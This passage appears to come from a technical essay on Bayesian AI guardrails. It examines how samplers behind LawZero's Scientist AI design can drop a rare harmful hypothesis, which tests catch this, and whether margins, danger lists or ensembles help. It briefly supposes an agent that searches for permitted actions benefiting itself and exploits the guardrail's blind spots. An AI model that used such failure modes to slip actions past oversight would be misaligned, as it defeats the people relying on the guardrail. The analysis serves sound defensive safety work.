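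If the sampler is a language model that writes theories as text, the probability of one exact text is easy to compute, because the model can write it in only one way, from left to right. But the same theory can have many wordings, so the team has to add up the probabilities of those wordings before concluding that the model has dropped the theory.

### Comparing ratios

The estimate of $q(C)$ cannot reveal a fault until the team compares it with the posterior, which depends on the unknown $Z$. As before, comparing C with a common hypothesis such as A avoids the problem, because $Z$ cancels. The factor by which C falls short is

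$$\frac{R(C)/R(A)}{q(C)/q(A)} = \frac{0.0001/0.006}{0.000001/0.606} \approx 10{,}000$$

The comparison hypothesis should be one the sampler draws often. If the sampler had lost A and C in the same proportion and produced only B, the ratio of A to C would still look correct. Comparing C with several common hypotheses guards against this.

Flow Consistency in Subgraphs, a closely related test by da Silva and colleagues, compares rescaled probabilities within small groups. If a faulty sampler supplies the groups, they seldom include C, but a team can deliberately pair C with A. Even then the distance is only 0.016, so the logarithm of the ratio gives a much clearer warning. With randomly chosen groups, the paper's statistical bound also includes a sampling error that shrinks slowly, and reducing it to 0.001 at 95% confidence would take about six million groups.

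If the ratio is low, the team can check the forward probabilities along C's paths to find out why the sampler dropped C, since they can show which step it rarely takes. da Silva and colleagues show that an error early in the construction can do more damage than the same error near the end, because it affects everything built from that point. If the sampler almost never adds the first mechanism that C needs, other theories that need that mechanism are probably missing too, and the team should add some of them to the list.

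The network's design can also be at fault. Many GFlowNets for graphs use a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring nodes and cannot distinguish some arrangements of them. When it cannot distinguish two possible additions, the policy has to give them the same probability, whatever their rewards. In four small tests, da Silva and colleagues gave two possible final graphs rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. An ordinary graph network drew them equally often throughout training, while a version that also used the graph each addition would produce learned the right proportions. If C's ratio does not improve with more visits to C, the team should consider this explanation before training further.

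### From ratios to missing harm

The ratio does not show how much a shortfall matters, since that also depends on the hypothesis's posterior and on the harm it predicts. The harm-weighted missing mass includes both. Over a list $L$ of hypotheses, it is

$$M_L(a) = \sum_{h \in L} \max\left(\frac{R(h)}{\hat Z} - q(h),\; 0\right) P(\text{harm} \mid a, h, D)$$

Here $\hat Z$ is the team's best estimate of the normalising constant. The sampler's value of 0.0099 omits C, so the team adds C's reward of 0.0001 to get 0.01. C's contribution is (0.01 − 0.000001) × 0.9, or about 0.0090. A and B contribute nothing, so the total is about nine times the guardrail's threshold of 0.001.

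If $\hat Z$ is right, the result is a lower bound on the harm-weighted missing mass over the whole space, because hypotheses outside the list can only add to it. If the sampler has also lost an important harmless theory, $\hat Z$ is too low and C's contribution is overestimated. For example, if it lost an unlisted harmless theory with reward 0.09, the correct $Z$ would be 0.1 and C's contribution would be only about 0.0009.

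If a danger consists of many similar hypotheses, like the earlier 1,000 variants of C, testing only one makes the problem look negligible. A team can estimate the total contribution by testing 50 variants chosen at random and multiplying their average contribution by 1,000. For a cautious-theory rule, even this total may understate the danger, so the team should look at the ratio of every hypothesis that belongs in the plausible set.

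The list loses its value as a test if the team also trains on it. Putting C in the replay buffer would probably restore C without improving the sampler's coverage of unlisted dangers. A safer approach is to split the list at random, train on one half and test on the other. If 60 held-out hypotheses all pass, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of hypotheses from the same source would fail. That figure does not cover dangers that the experts and language models would never suggest.

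### Small problems with known answers

None of these measurements is trustworthy until a team has tested them on a problem with a known answer. The 29,281 causal graphs on five variables, which Deleu and colleagues enumerated in 2022, make a convenient test. A computer can calculate the exact posterior probability of each graph. It can also calculate the exact probability that the sampler produces each graph, by working up from the empty graph one arrow at a time. This is a small calculation because there are fewer than 300,000 ways to add one arrow to one of these graphs.

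The published experiment was an early demonstration of accuracy and did not include a rare harmful graph. It did compare the sampler's estimates with the correct values for one quantity close to a harm estimate, the probability that a directed path connects two variables. If an action on a heater is harmful exactly when a causal path leads from the heater to the pressure in a tank, the posterior predictive harm is the probability of that path. But the reported correlation covers all pairs of variables, so it can be close to 1 even if the sampler assigns zero probability to a few paths whose correct probability is 0.01.

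To adapt the experiment, a team could choose a harmful graph in advance, simulate many datasets from other graphs, and compute the exact posterior for each dataset. It would keep the datasets that give the harmful graph a posterior probability near 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001, train a sampler on each, and compare the sampler's probability for the harmful graph with the exact value. The harmful graph should differ from the most likely graph by one arrow in some tests and by several in others, since a sampler can drop a hypothesis because it is rare or because it is hard to reach.

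Passive observations often don't show which of two correlated variables causes the other, so a harmful graph and a harmless one may fit the data equally well and have equal posteriors. To make the harmful graph rare, the team may need data from experiments that change one of the variables, or a prior that favours the harmless graph. More data makes a false graph rarer, but Deleu and colleagues warn that their method may have difficulty as the dataset grows.

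A team can use the same problems to check how reliable the other tests are. It could take an accurate sampler, cut its probability for the harmful graph by a factor of 10,000, and see whether the tilted search finds the graph and the ratio test measures the shortfall correctly. It should also run the tests on the original sampler to count false alarms.

### Why pooled calibration checks miss rare hypotheses

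Simulation-based calibration is a common check for samplers that work on many datasets. It draws a hypothesis from the prior, simulates a dataset from that hypothesis, and runs the sampler on the dataset to get a set of posterior draws. It then ranks the true hypothesis among those draws by some number, such as how many arrows each hypothesis has. If the sampler is exact and ties are broken at random, every rank appears about equally often over many repetitions.

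A hypothesis with a prior of 0.001 is true in about one of every 1,000 simulations. If the sampler never produces it, about one rank in 1,000 may be wrong. Sorting 1,000 ranks into 20 bins would put about 50 in each, plus or minus 7 from chance alone, so one wrong rank would not be noticeable.

A higher prior does not solve the problem. C has a prior of 0.2, so it would be the true theory in about 200 of the 1,000 simulations, but most of those datasets would favour it. As in neural posterior estimation, very few of them would resemble the real data. A network that ignores the data and returns the prior also passes the check, because the true hypotheses follow the prior over all simulations.

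A more useful check is to simulate every dataset from the harmful theory, C. The lower bound behind the plausible-set rule implies that if C is true and has a prior of 0.2, its exact posterior falls below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 in at most 5% of datasets. A team can simulate 100 datasets from C and estimate the sampler's probability for C on each. If 12 or more of these estimates are below 0.01, the sampler is almost certainly at fault, since an exact posterior would produce that many less than 1% of the time. The same check works for a theory with a prior of 0.001, where the threshold is 0.00005. The team doesn't need to compute the exact posterior, but if the sampler is trained for a single dataset, they have to retrain it for each simulation. The check also provides little evidence about how the sampler handles datasets that count strongly against C, because these are rare when C is true.

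### Coverage scores that need reference samples

Researchers often evaluate image generators by comparing generated samples with real images. A team testing a guardrail's sampler could similarly compare its samples with draws from the exact posterior, if the team can enumerate it, or from a long, trustworthy MCMC run.

A common coverage score measures the share of reference samples whose neighbourhood contains at least one generated sample. Because neighbourhoods overlap, a few generated samples can make a large region look well covered. *CADMA* (2026) corrects this by matching each generated sample to at most one reference sample. It takes equal numbers of both, finds the largest set of matches within the neighbourhoods, and reports the share of reference samples that have a match.

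The separate "mode dropping" score is easy to misread because it excludes regions with no generated samples. It is the share of reference samples that have a generated sample nearby but no match of their own, so it measures only regions with too few samples. In a test with seven clusters, the researchers gradually moved samples from six of them to the seventh. The mode-dropping score rose at first, then fell when the six clusters became empty. The overall coverage score kept falling, so a guardrail team should monitor that score.

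In four tests with known answers, two on artificial clusters and two on photographs, CADMA's coverage score had an average error of 0.027, compared with 0.035 for the best earlier score and 0.213 for a widely used one. Losing C would reduce coverage by only 0.01, well below CADMA's average error. CADMA could also count C as covered even if the sampler dropped it. Its neighbourhoods usually extend to the 70th-nearest reference sample, but 1,000 reference draws include C only about ten times, so the neighbourhood around C could reach draws of A or B. CADMA limits each radius to the average, which should prevent this if C is very different from A, but perhaps not if they differ by one arrow.

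The paper that introduced the method does not test it on graphs. When the posterior has been enumerated, comparing probabilities directly is simpler and more precise. A score like CADMA could be more useful for hypotheses with continuous parameters, where it can also identify individual reference samples that the generator misses. For one image generator, the missed samples included images of old-fashioned aircraft and roosters.

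### Beyond five variables

Good results on five variables may not carry over to larger problems. Deleu and colleagues also used 5,400 measurements of 11 proteins under nine experimental conditions. Earlier researchers had calculated the exact probability of each arrow for these data, using a method that avoids listing every graph. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the exact probabilities scored 0.816 at picking out the accepted arrows, compared with 0.700 for the GFlowNet's probabilities and 0.665 for those of an MCMC method. Because the exact calculation gives only arrow probabilities, it can't be used to check whether the sampler has lost a particular graph.

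Joining two five-variable problems would give a larger test with a known posterior probability for every graph. If the prior forbids arrows between the two groups of variables, the posterior of a combined graph is the product of the posteriors of its two halves. The combined problem has about 857 million graphs, and a team could make disaster depend on both halves having an unlikely graph. But the sampler could pass by learning the halves separately, so this test is easier than finding a single danger that involves all ten variables.

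## What the guardrail should do when hypotheses may still be missing

A sampler can pass every available test and still have dropped theory C, because no finite search can rule out a missing hypothesis. Guardrail designers therefore have to decide how far to trust a harm estimate that looks reliable. They can add a safety margin, hold back certain actions, score known dangers separately, or combine several samplers. A margin is the simplest option, but with current tests it would have to be so large that a strict guardrail would block everything.

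### Adding a margin for missing mass

Let η be the largest share of the posterior that the sampler may have lost, and let $\hat H$ be its estimate of posterior predictive harm. If the sampler still has the right proportions among the hypotheses it kept, the correct figure is $(1-\eta)\hat H$ plus η times the average harm probability under the lost ones. That average cannot exceed 1, so

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) \;\le\; (1-\eta)\,\hat H + \eta$$

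Robust statistics uses the same formula. *Optimal Transport for $\epsilon$-Contaminated Credal Sets* (2024) gives it for a model in which a share ε of the probability could lie anywhere at all, and credits it to a 1990 paper by Wasserman and Kadane. (If the sampler also has the wrong proportions among the hypotheses it kept, the limit is the estimate plus the missing mass, which is nearly the same for small numbers.)

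In the running example, the faulty sampler estimates the harm at 0.0001 and the threshold is 0.001. The action passes only if η is below about 0.0009. If η is above 0.001, the bound exceeds the threshold for every action, even one with an estimated harm of zero.

Current tests cannot support such a small η. When Xu's search-based check passed its own test, its estimate was usually within 0.01 of the true missing mass. If η is set to 0.01 on this basis, a threshold of 0.05 would let through any action whose estimated probability of harm is below about 0.04. That might be acceptable if the harm is a spoiled batch of chemicals, but for an explosion, with a threshold of 0.001, the same η would block every action.

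The bound is a worst case, and a team might prefer to average over its uncertainty about the sampler. Suppose it gives a 5% chance that the sampler has lost harmful hypotheses with 1% of the posterior, and a 95% chance that it has lost nothing. The expected harm is then at most about 0.0006, and the guardrail can allow the action. But most of that figure comes from the team's opinion of the sampler. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that a probability estimate is suspect when the chance of a flaw in the argument behind it is much larger than the estimate, and uses risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider as a test case. Here the 5% chance of a fault is 500 times the sampler's estimate, so the team needs separate evidence for the 5%, such as a record of how often similar samplers lost a hypothesis on problems with known answers.

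The margin could also be smaller if the lost hypotheses rarely predicted harm. If they gave an action an average harm probability of 5%, an η of 0.01 would add only 0.0005. But nobody can compute that average for hypotheses they haven't found, and an agent that searches for permitted actions will tend to find actions for which the average is high.

Cautious-theory rules need a different calculation, because one missing theory can raise their estimate to almost 1. Under the plausible-set rule, if the most probable theory has a posterior of 0.60, every other member of the set has a posterior of at least 0.6α. Ruling out a missing member therefore requires η below 0.006 for α = 0.01, or below 0.00006 for α = 0.0001. The relative rule in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues can be stricter still. If abstaining carries a harm probability of 0.0001 and the guardrail withholds answers that would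 raise the odds of harm by 10%, a missing mass of about 0.00001 is enough to change the decision.

### When to abstain

The 2026 design returns "noprediction" when the guardrail withholds an answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55% chance that they would. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, and returns "noprediction" instead.

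This kind of abstention depends on the harm estimate, so it fails whenever the estimate is too low. Bengio and colleagues also recommend abstaining when uncertainty is large, and they treat the entropy of an answer (how far it is from a confident yes or no) as a sign of insufficient computation. But dropping C lowers this entropy. A harm probability of 0.0091 has an entropy of about 0.052 nats, while 0.0001 has about 0.001, so the wrong answer looks much more certain than the correct one. The remaining hypotheses, A and B, also agree with each other, since both give 0.0001.

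The guardrail therefore has to decide when to abstain using something other than the sampler's answers. If the plant's records stop at 150 °C, for instance, the guardrail could send every process above that temperature to an engineer. This would catch the runaway reaction in theory C even if nobody had written C down. But it would also delay many harmless new processes and miss dangers that arise under familiar conditions.

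Refusing to act can be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the conservative choice, and say that other situations need a separate analysis. Suppose a tank is overheating, and the sampler estimates a harm probability of 0.02 if the agent does nothing and 0.0001 if it opens a valve. With η = 0.01, the probability of harm from opening the valve could be as high as 0.0101, ten times the usual threshold. But the probability of harm from doing nothing is at least 0.99 × 0.02, or 0.0198. Opening the valve is therefore safer whatever the missing hypotheses predict, but a guardrail that only compared the action's risk with a fixed threshold would block it.

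### Scoring a permanent list of dangers

A guardrail can also keep a list of harmful hypotheses and score each one directly, so that their weights no longer depend on the sampler. Let $L$ be the list. Let $Z_{\text{rest}}$ be the sampler's normalising constant multiplied by the share of its draws that are not on the list, and let $\hat H_{\text{rest}}$ be the average harm over those draws. The combined estimate is

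$$\hat H_L = \frac{Z_{\text{rest}}\,\hat H_{\text{rest}} + \sum_{h \in L} R(h)\,P(\text{harm} \mid a, h, D)}{Z_{\text{rest}} + \sum_{h \in L} R(h)}$$

If C is on the list, the numerator in the running example is 0.0099 × 0.0001 + 0.0001 × 0.9, and the denominator is 0.01. The result is 0.0091, the correct posterior predictive harm, even though the sampler almost never draws C. Removing listed hypotheses from the draws prevents double counting, so the formula also gives 0.0091 when the sampler works.

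The guardrail needs to recompute the scores only when the data change, but it must compute each hypothesis's harm probability for every new action. It can skip this second computation for hypotheses with a negligible posterior. If 10,000 listed hypotheses each have a posterior below 10<sup>−8</sup>, together they add less than 0.0001 to the estimate. The guardrail should still keep them on the list, because new data can make them plausible again. Twenty observations, each twice as probable under one of these hypotheses as under the alternatives, would raise its posterior from 10<sup>−8</sup> to about 0.01.

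The list can still serve as a test of the sampler when the guardrail uses it this way, as long as the sampler never trains on it. But the list protects only against dangers that somebody has written in the sampler's language, and if a danger has many variants, the guardrail needs an estimate of their combined score. The margin for missing mass must still cover hypotheses that are in neither the list nor the sampler's draws, and nobody has published a measurement of how much a list reduces that mass.

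### Combining samplers that may share a fault

Using several samplers could help if they drop different hypotheses. Suppose each of five samplers has a 10% chance of dropping C. If the failures are independent, all five drop it in one case out of 100,000. But if C is so hard to find in 8% of cases that any sampler would drop it, all five drop it at least 8% of the time, and adding more samplers cannot bring the rate below 8%.

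Studies of language models suggest that shared errors are common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that in many high-risk errors of three-model medical ensembles, all three models agreed, and that models tended to fail together with high confidence.

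Choosing models from different companies is a weak safeguard. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than chance, and recommends measuring how models behave instead of counting providers. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) found substantial correlations between errors when models shared algorithms, training data or a base model. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), more capable models also make more similar mistakes, even after correcting for the agreement expected from their high accuracy.

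Ensembles still help in some settings. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews research on AI-written software, including a study in which a majority vote among three versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another study it cites, combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors had been independent.

None of this research tested posterior samplers, but the samplers in a guardrail would normally share data, a score and a hypothesis language, and perhaps a base model. The nine GFlowNets were trained separately, yet all missed the same outer region, which held 80% of the target probability.

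The guardrail can compute the score of any hypothesis a sampler proposes, so it needs only one sampler to find C. Models that answer questions lack this advantage. In the Colombian test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but no voting rule could identify which one. The guardrail can draw from all five samplers and weight each draw by its score divided by the average probability that the five give it. If only one sampler keeps C, with probability 0.01, C appears about once in 500 draws, and the weights restore its correct share. A majority vote on whether to block would discard that sampler's warning.

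The table below compares these responses for two actions, one dangerous and one safe. Both have a harm probability of 0.0001 under A and B. Under C, the probability rises to 0.9 for the dangerous action and stays at 0.0001 for the safe one.

| Response after the main sampler drops C | Estimate for the dangerous action | Estimate for the safe action | Decision at a threshold of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
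| None | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | Allows both |
| Margin with η = 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | Allows both |
| Margin with η = 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 | Blocks both |
| List that includes C | 0.0091 | 0.0001 | Blocks only the dangerous one |
| List without C | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | Allows both |
| Five samplers, one of which keeps C | 0.0091 | 0.0001 | Blocks only the dangerous one |
| Five samplers, all of which drop C | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | Allows both |

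The faulty sampler gives the two actions the same estimate, so a margin cannot separate them at any η. The list and the combined samplers can separate them, but only if someone or something has found C.

Controls that do not rely on a posterior are less likely to fail when the sampler misses a hypothesis. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes surrounding LawZero's system with varied and partly independent controls of this kind. For example, a pressure-relief valve in a chemical plant works whether or not the sampler draws C.

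### LawZero's Predictor and Explainer

Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. Bengio and colleagues published a theoretical safety argument for the design in 2026. The argument does not rely on a single network that samples complete theories of the world.

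The central network, the Predictor, receives a statement and some context in ordinary language and returns the probability that the statement is true. For example, it might give 0.05 to "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030". It is trained to match the exact Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset that separates established facts from records of what people have said.

A second network, the Explainer, proposes a few latent statements for each question. These are statements that nobody has observed to be true or false but that could help explain the answer. For a question about heating a tank, one might be "this mixture has a runaway reaction above 200 °C". The system draws truth values for these statements using the Predictor's probabilities, and it can average its answer over several draws.

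This design can lose C if the Explainer never proposes the relevant statement or the Predictor gives it far too low a probability. Even if both networks work perfectly, a small number of draws can miss C. If C has a probability of 0.01 and the system draws 20 sets of truth values, there is an 82% chance that C is false in all of them. The average is then 0.0001 instead of 0.0091. The system could avoid this by computing the answer for both truth values of each serious danger and weighting the two results.

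*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that the hypothesis generator need not meet the same safety standard as the probability estimator, because the estimator checks the generator's arguments. It compares this to proof systems, in which a trustworthy verifier checks the work of an untrusted prover. This check defends well against misleading proposals but does nothing about missing ones. An estimator that receives only hypotheses A and B can score both correctly without ever evaluating C.

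Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer's latent statements to include the truth of any claim that a question attributes to someone. The Explainer would therefore have to consider the danger if a question quoted a chemist's warning, but the rule does not cover a question about heating the tank that omits the warning.

### What the accuracy argument promises

The accuracy argument depends on Assumption 4.13, a convergence assumption about the questions the system will meet in use. As training continues, the share of these questions on which the Predictor differs from the exact posterior by more than δ must shrink to zero, as must δ itself. The paper does not prove that any training method achieves this.

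Under Claim 4.18, if the Predictor's error is at most δ and its answer lies more than δ inside an interval, then the exact posterior's answer lies in that interval too. With δ = 0.0005 and a threshold of 0.001, a guardrail could safely allow actions with an estimate below 0.0005. The guarantee covers all but a small fraction β of questions. Losing C produces an error of 0.009 on the dangerous action, so either δ is larger than the threshold or this question is one of the exceptions.

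Bengio and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions in Remark 4.15, noting that a Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on rare questions. They suggest extra caution where safety is critical. They define overconfidence using an adjustable level ρ. For low probabilities, an answer counts as a failure if it is below ρ/2 when the exact posterior gives more than ρ. With ρ = 0.001, losing C counts as a failure, since the answer is 0.0001 and the exact posterior gives 0.0091. It does not count with ρ = 0.05, because 0.0091 is below that level. A team that tests for overconfidence should therefore set ρ no higher than the guardrail's threshold.

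An agent searching for permitted actions that benefit it can make these rare questions common. Assumption 4.13 refers to questions in actual use, so it formally includes this case. But it treats the distribution of questions as fixed during training, and an agent that responds to each new version of the guardrail keeps changing that distribution.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

The safety argument asks how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a chosen harmful event by more than a set amount, compared with always abstaining. The exact posterior supplies the probabilities for this comparison. Theorem 5.26 states that at any step $t$ of training,

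$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor at step } t \text{ is dangerous}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Bengio and colleagues sort randomly initialised Predictors by training loss into narrow bands of equal width. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can raise the dangerous fraction within a band. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a trillion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion.

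The proof is short because the definitions bound the dangerous fraction in each band and the theorem sums over the bands. Nearly all of the argument is about why $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small, since according to the paper neither can be computed directly in practice. The paper argues that $R_{\text{shell}}$ should be small because a harmful plan needs many wrong risk estimates that fit together. $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers, so it does not directly select for such a pattern.

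The argument excludes uncoordinated mistakes that come from too little data or computation, and it leaves corrections for finite computation to other work.

### Whether a dropped hypothesis is an uncoordinated mistake

Mode dropping fits only half of that exclusion, because losing one theory is an honest error with coordinated effects. This is an inference from the paper's conditions; the paper does not state it.

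The definition of a dangerous Predictor does not mention causes, so a Predictor that approves a long series of harmful actions because it has lost C is as dangerous under Theorem 5.26 as one that does so deliberately. The theorem still holds, but the reasons for expecting $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small apply less clearly, because they depend on many separate errors having to coincide, and here one error produces all the others.

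Remark B.4 contains the concession about "flat" directions, which the loss barely penalises. In an invented example, a Predictor's errors can vary in a million independent directions, and it becomes dangerous if the underestimation of C makes up at least 1% of its total squared error. If the loss penalises all directions equally, a formula in the appendix puts the dangerous fraction of Predictors at a given loss below about 10<sup>−17,800</sup>. Now suppose the loss penalises the underestimation of C 10,000 times less than any other error. At the same loss, the underestimation of C makes up about 1% of the squared error on average, and about a third of Predictors are dangerous.

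Near the exact posterior, both KL divergences tend to be nearly flat in the directions that change a rare hypothesis's score. When a hypothesis has a low posterior probability, the penalty for a small change in its score is roughly proportional to that probability. For the same change, the penalty for a hypothesis with a posterior of 0.0001 is therefore about 2,400 times smaller than for theory A. Nobody has measured whether the same holds for the Predictor's own loss.

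Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for evidence against a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ by searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar losses. To adapt this to mode dropping, a team could train 100 Predictors on a small artificial world with one planted danger, whose exact posterior is 0.01, and count how many of the resulting guardrails allow the harmful actions. If 30 did, the product of $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ for that harm would have to be about 0.3 or more, and the theorem would offer little protection. If none did, the team could be 95% confident that the failure rate in that world was below about 3%.

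### Reasons the design could avoid the problem

The paper requires only a loss whose unique minimum is the exact posterior, so LawZero's designers are not tied to reverse KL and could choose a loss that heavily penalises missing hypotheses. The error still has to show up in the loss during training, so the paper also requires that questions about harm receive a guaranteed share of the training weight.

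How much this helps depends on which questions the designers include. With a logarithmic loss, answering 0.0001 instead of 0.0091 raises the loss on a single question by about 0.032. If a tenth of the weight goes to questions about harm, and C affects one in a thousand of them, losing C raises the total loss by about 0.000003. If the designers add enough questions about high-temperature processes that C affects a tenth of the harm questions, the increase is a hundred times larger. They would need some reason to suspect high temperatures, but not knowledge of the exact mechanism.

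Conservative initialisation is a more general protection. The 2026 design starts from random weights instead of an existing language model, and the paper suggests starting with log-odds near zero, so that every action has an initial harm probability near one half. Training then has to bring the estimate down. The log-odds for the dangerous action should end at about −4.7, and they reach −9.2 only if the Predictor learns to ignore C. If training stops early, the guardrail is likely to be too cautious. A sampler of complete theories lacks this protection because it starts by giving almost every theory a negligible probability. But the benefit could disappear if the network learns from thousands of harmless actions that new actions are generally safe, and applies this to the high-temperature process before it has learned about C.

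The paper also relies on margins and abstention to handle remaining errors. It says approximation errors should show up as higher loss or greater uncertainty, which would signal when the guardrail needs to be careful. Dropping a hypothesis may cause neither, since it can add very little to the loss and makes the answer look more certain. For future work, the paper proposes a separate estimator of the Predictor's error, so that the guardrail could adjust its threshold for safety-critical decisions. Training that estimator on planted dangers would be a sensible start, because an estimator trained only on the Predictor's own samples would also miss C.

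### Can anyone check the assumptions?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an essay posted to the discussion site LessWrong, objects to the 2024 harm bound on different grounds. The site's automated screening rejected the post under its rule against text written with the help of language models, so the essay has no authority beyond its argument. The bound requires the true theory to be in the hypothesis space with a non-zero prior. The essay argues that confirming this for a system that works in many domains means confirming that its model of the world is adequate, which the guarantee was supposed to establish. It adds that if the condition fails, no weaker version of the guarantee holds.

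The first objection is too strong. A hypothesis space of all computer programs contains every computable theory, and a prior based on program length gives each of them a non-zero probability. Designers can therefore meet the condition if some program can describe the world. The 2026 paper takes a similar approach. But no choice of language can ensure that a trained sampler ever produces the true theory. The essay's circularity objection is more serious for the sampler, because confirming full coverage would require knowing the posterior that the sampler was built to approximate.

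Partial checks can still avoid the circularity, because a team can plant a danger or score a listed hypothesis without knowing the rest of the posterior. A margin also provides the kind of fallback that the essay says is missing. The team can include in η its own probability that the true theory lies outside the hypothesis space, so that the bound rises gradually with that probability. If the team puts it at 1%, the worst-case harm estimate is at least 0.01 for every action, which rules out a threshold of 0.001 even if the sampler makes no errors.
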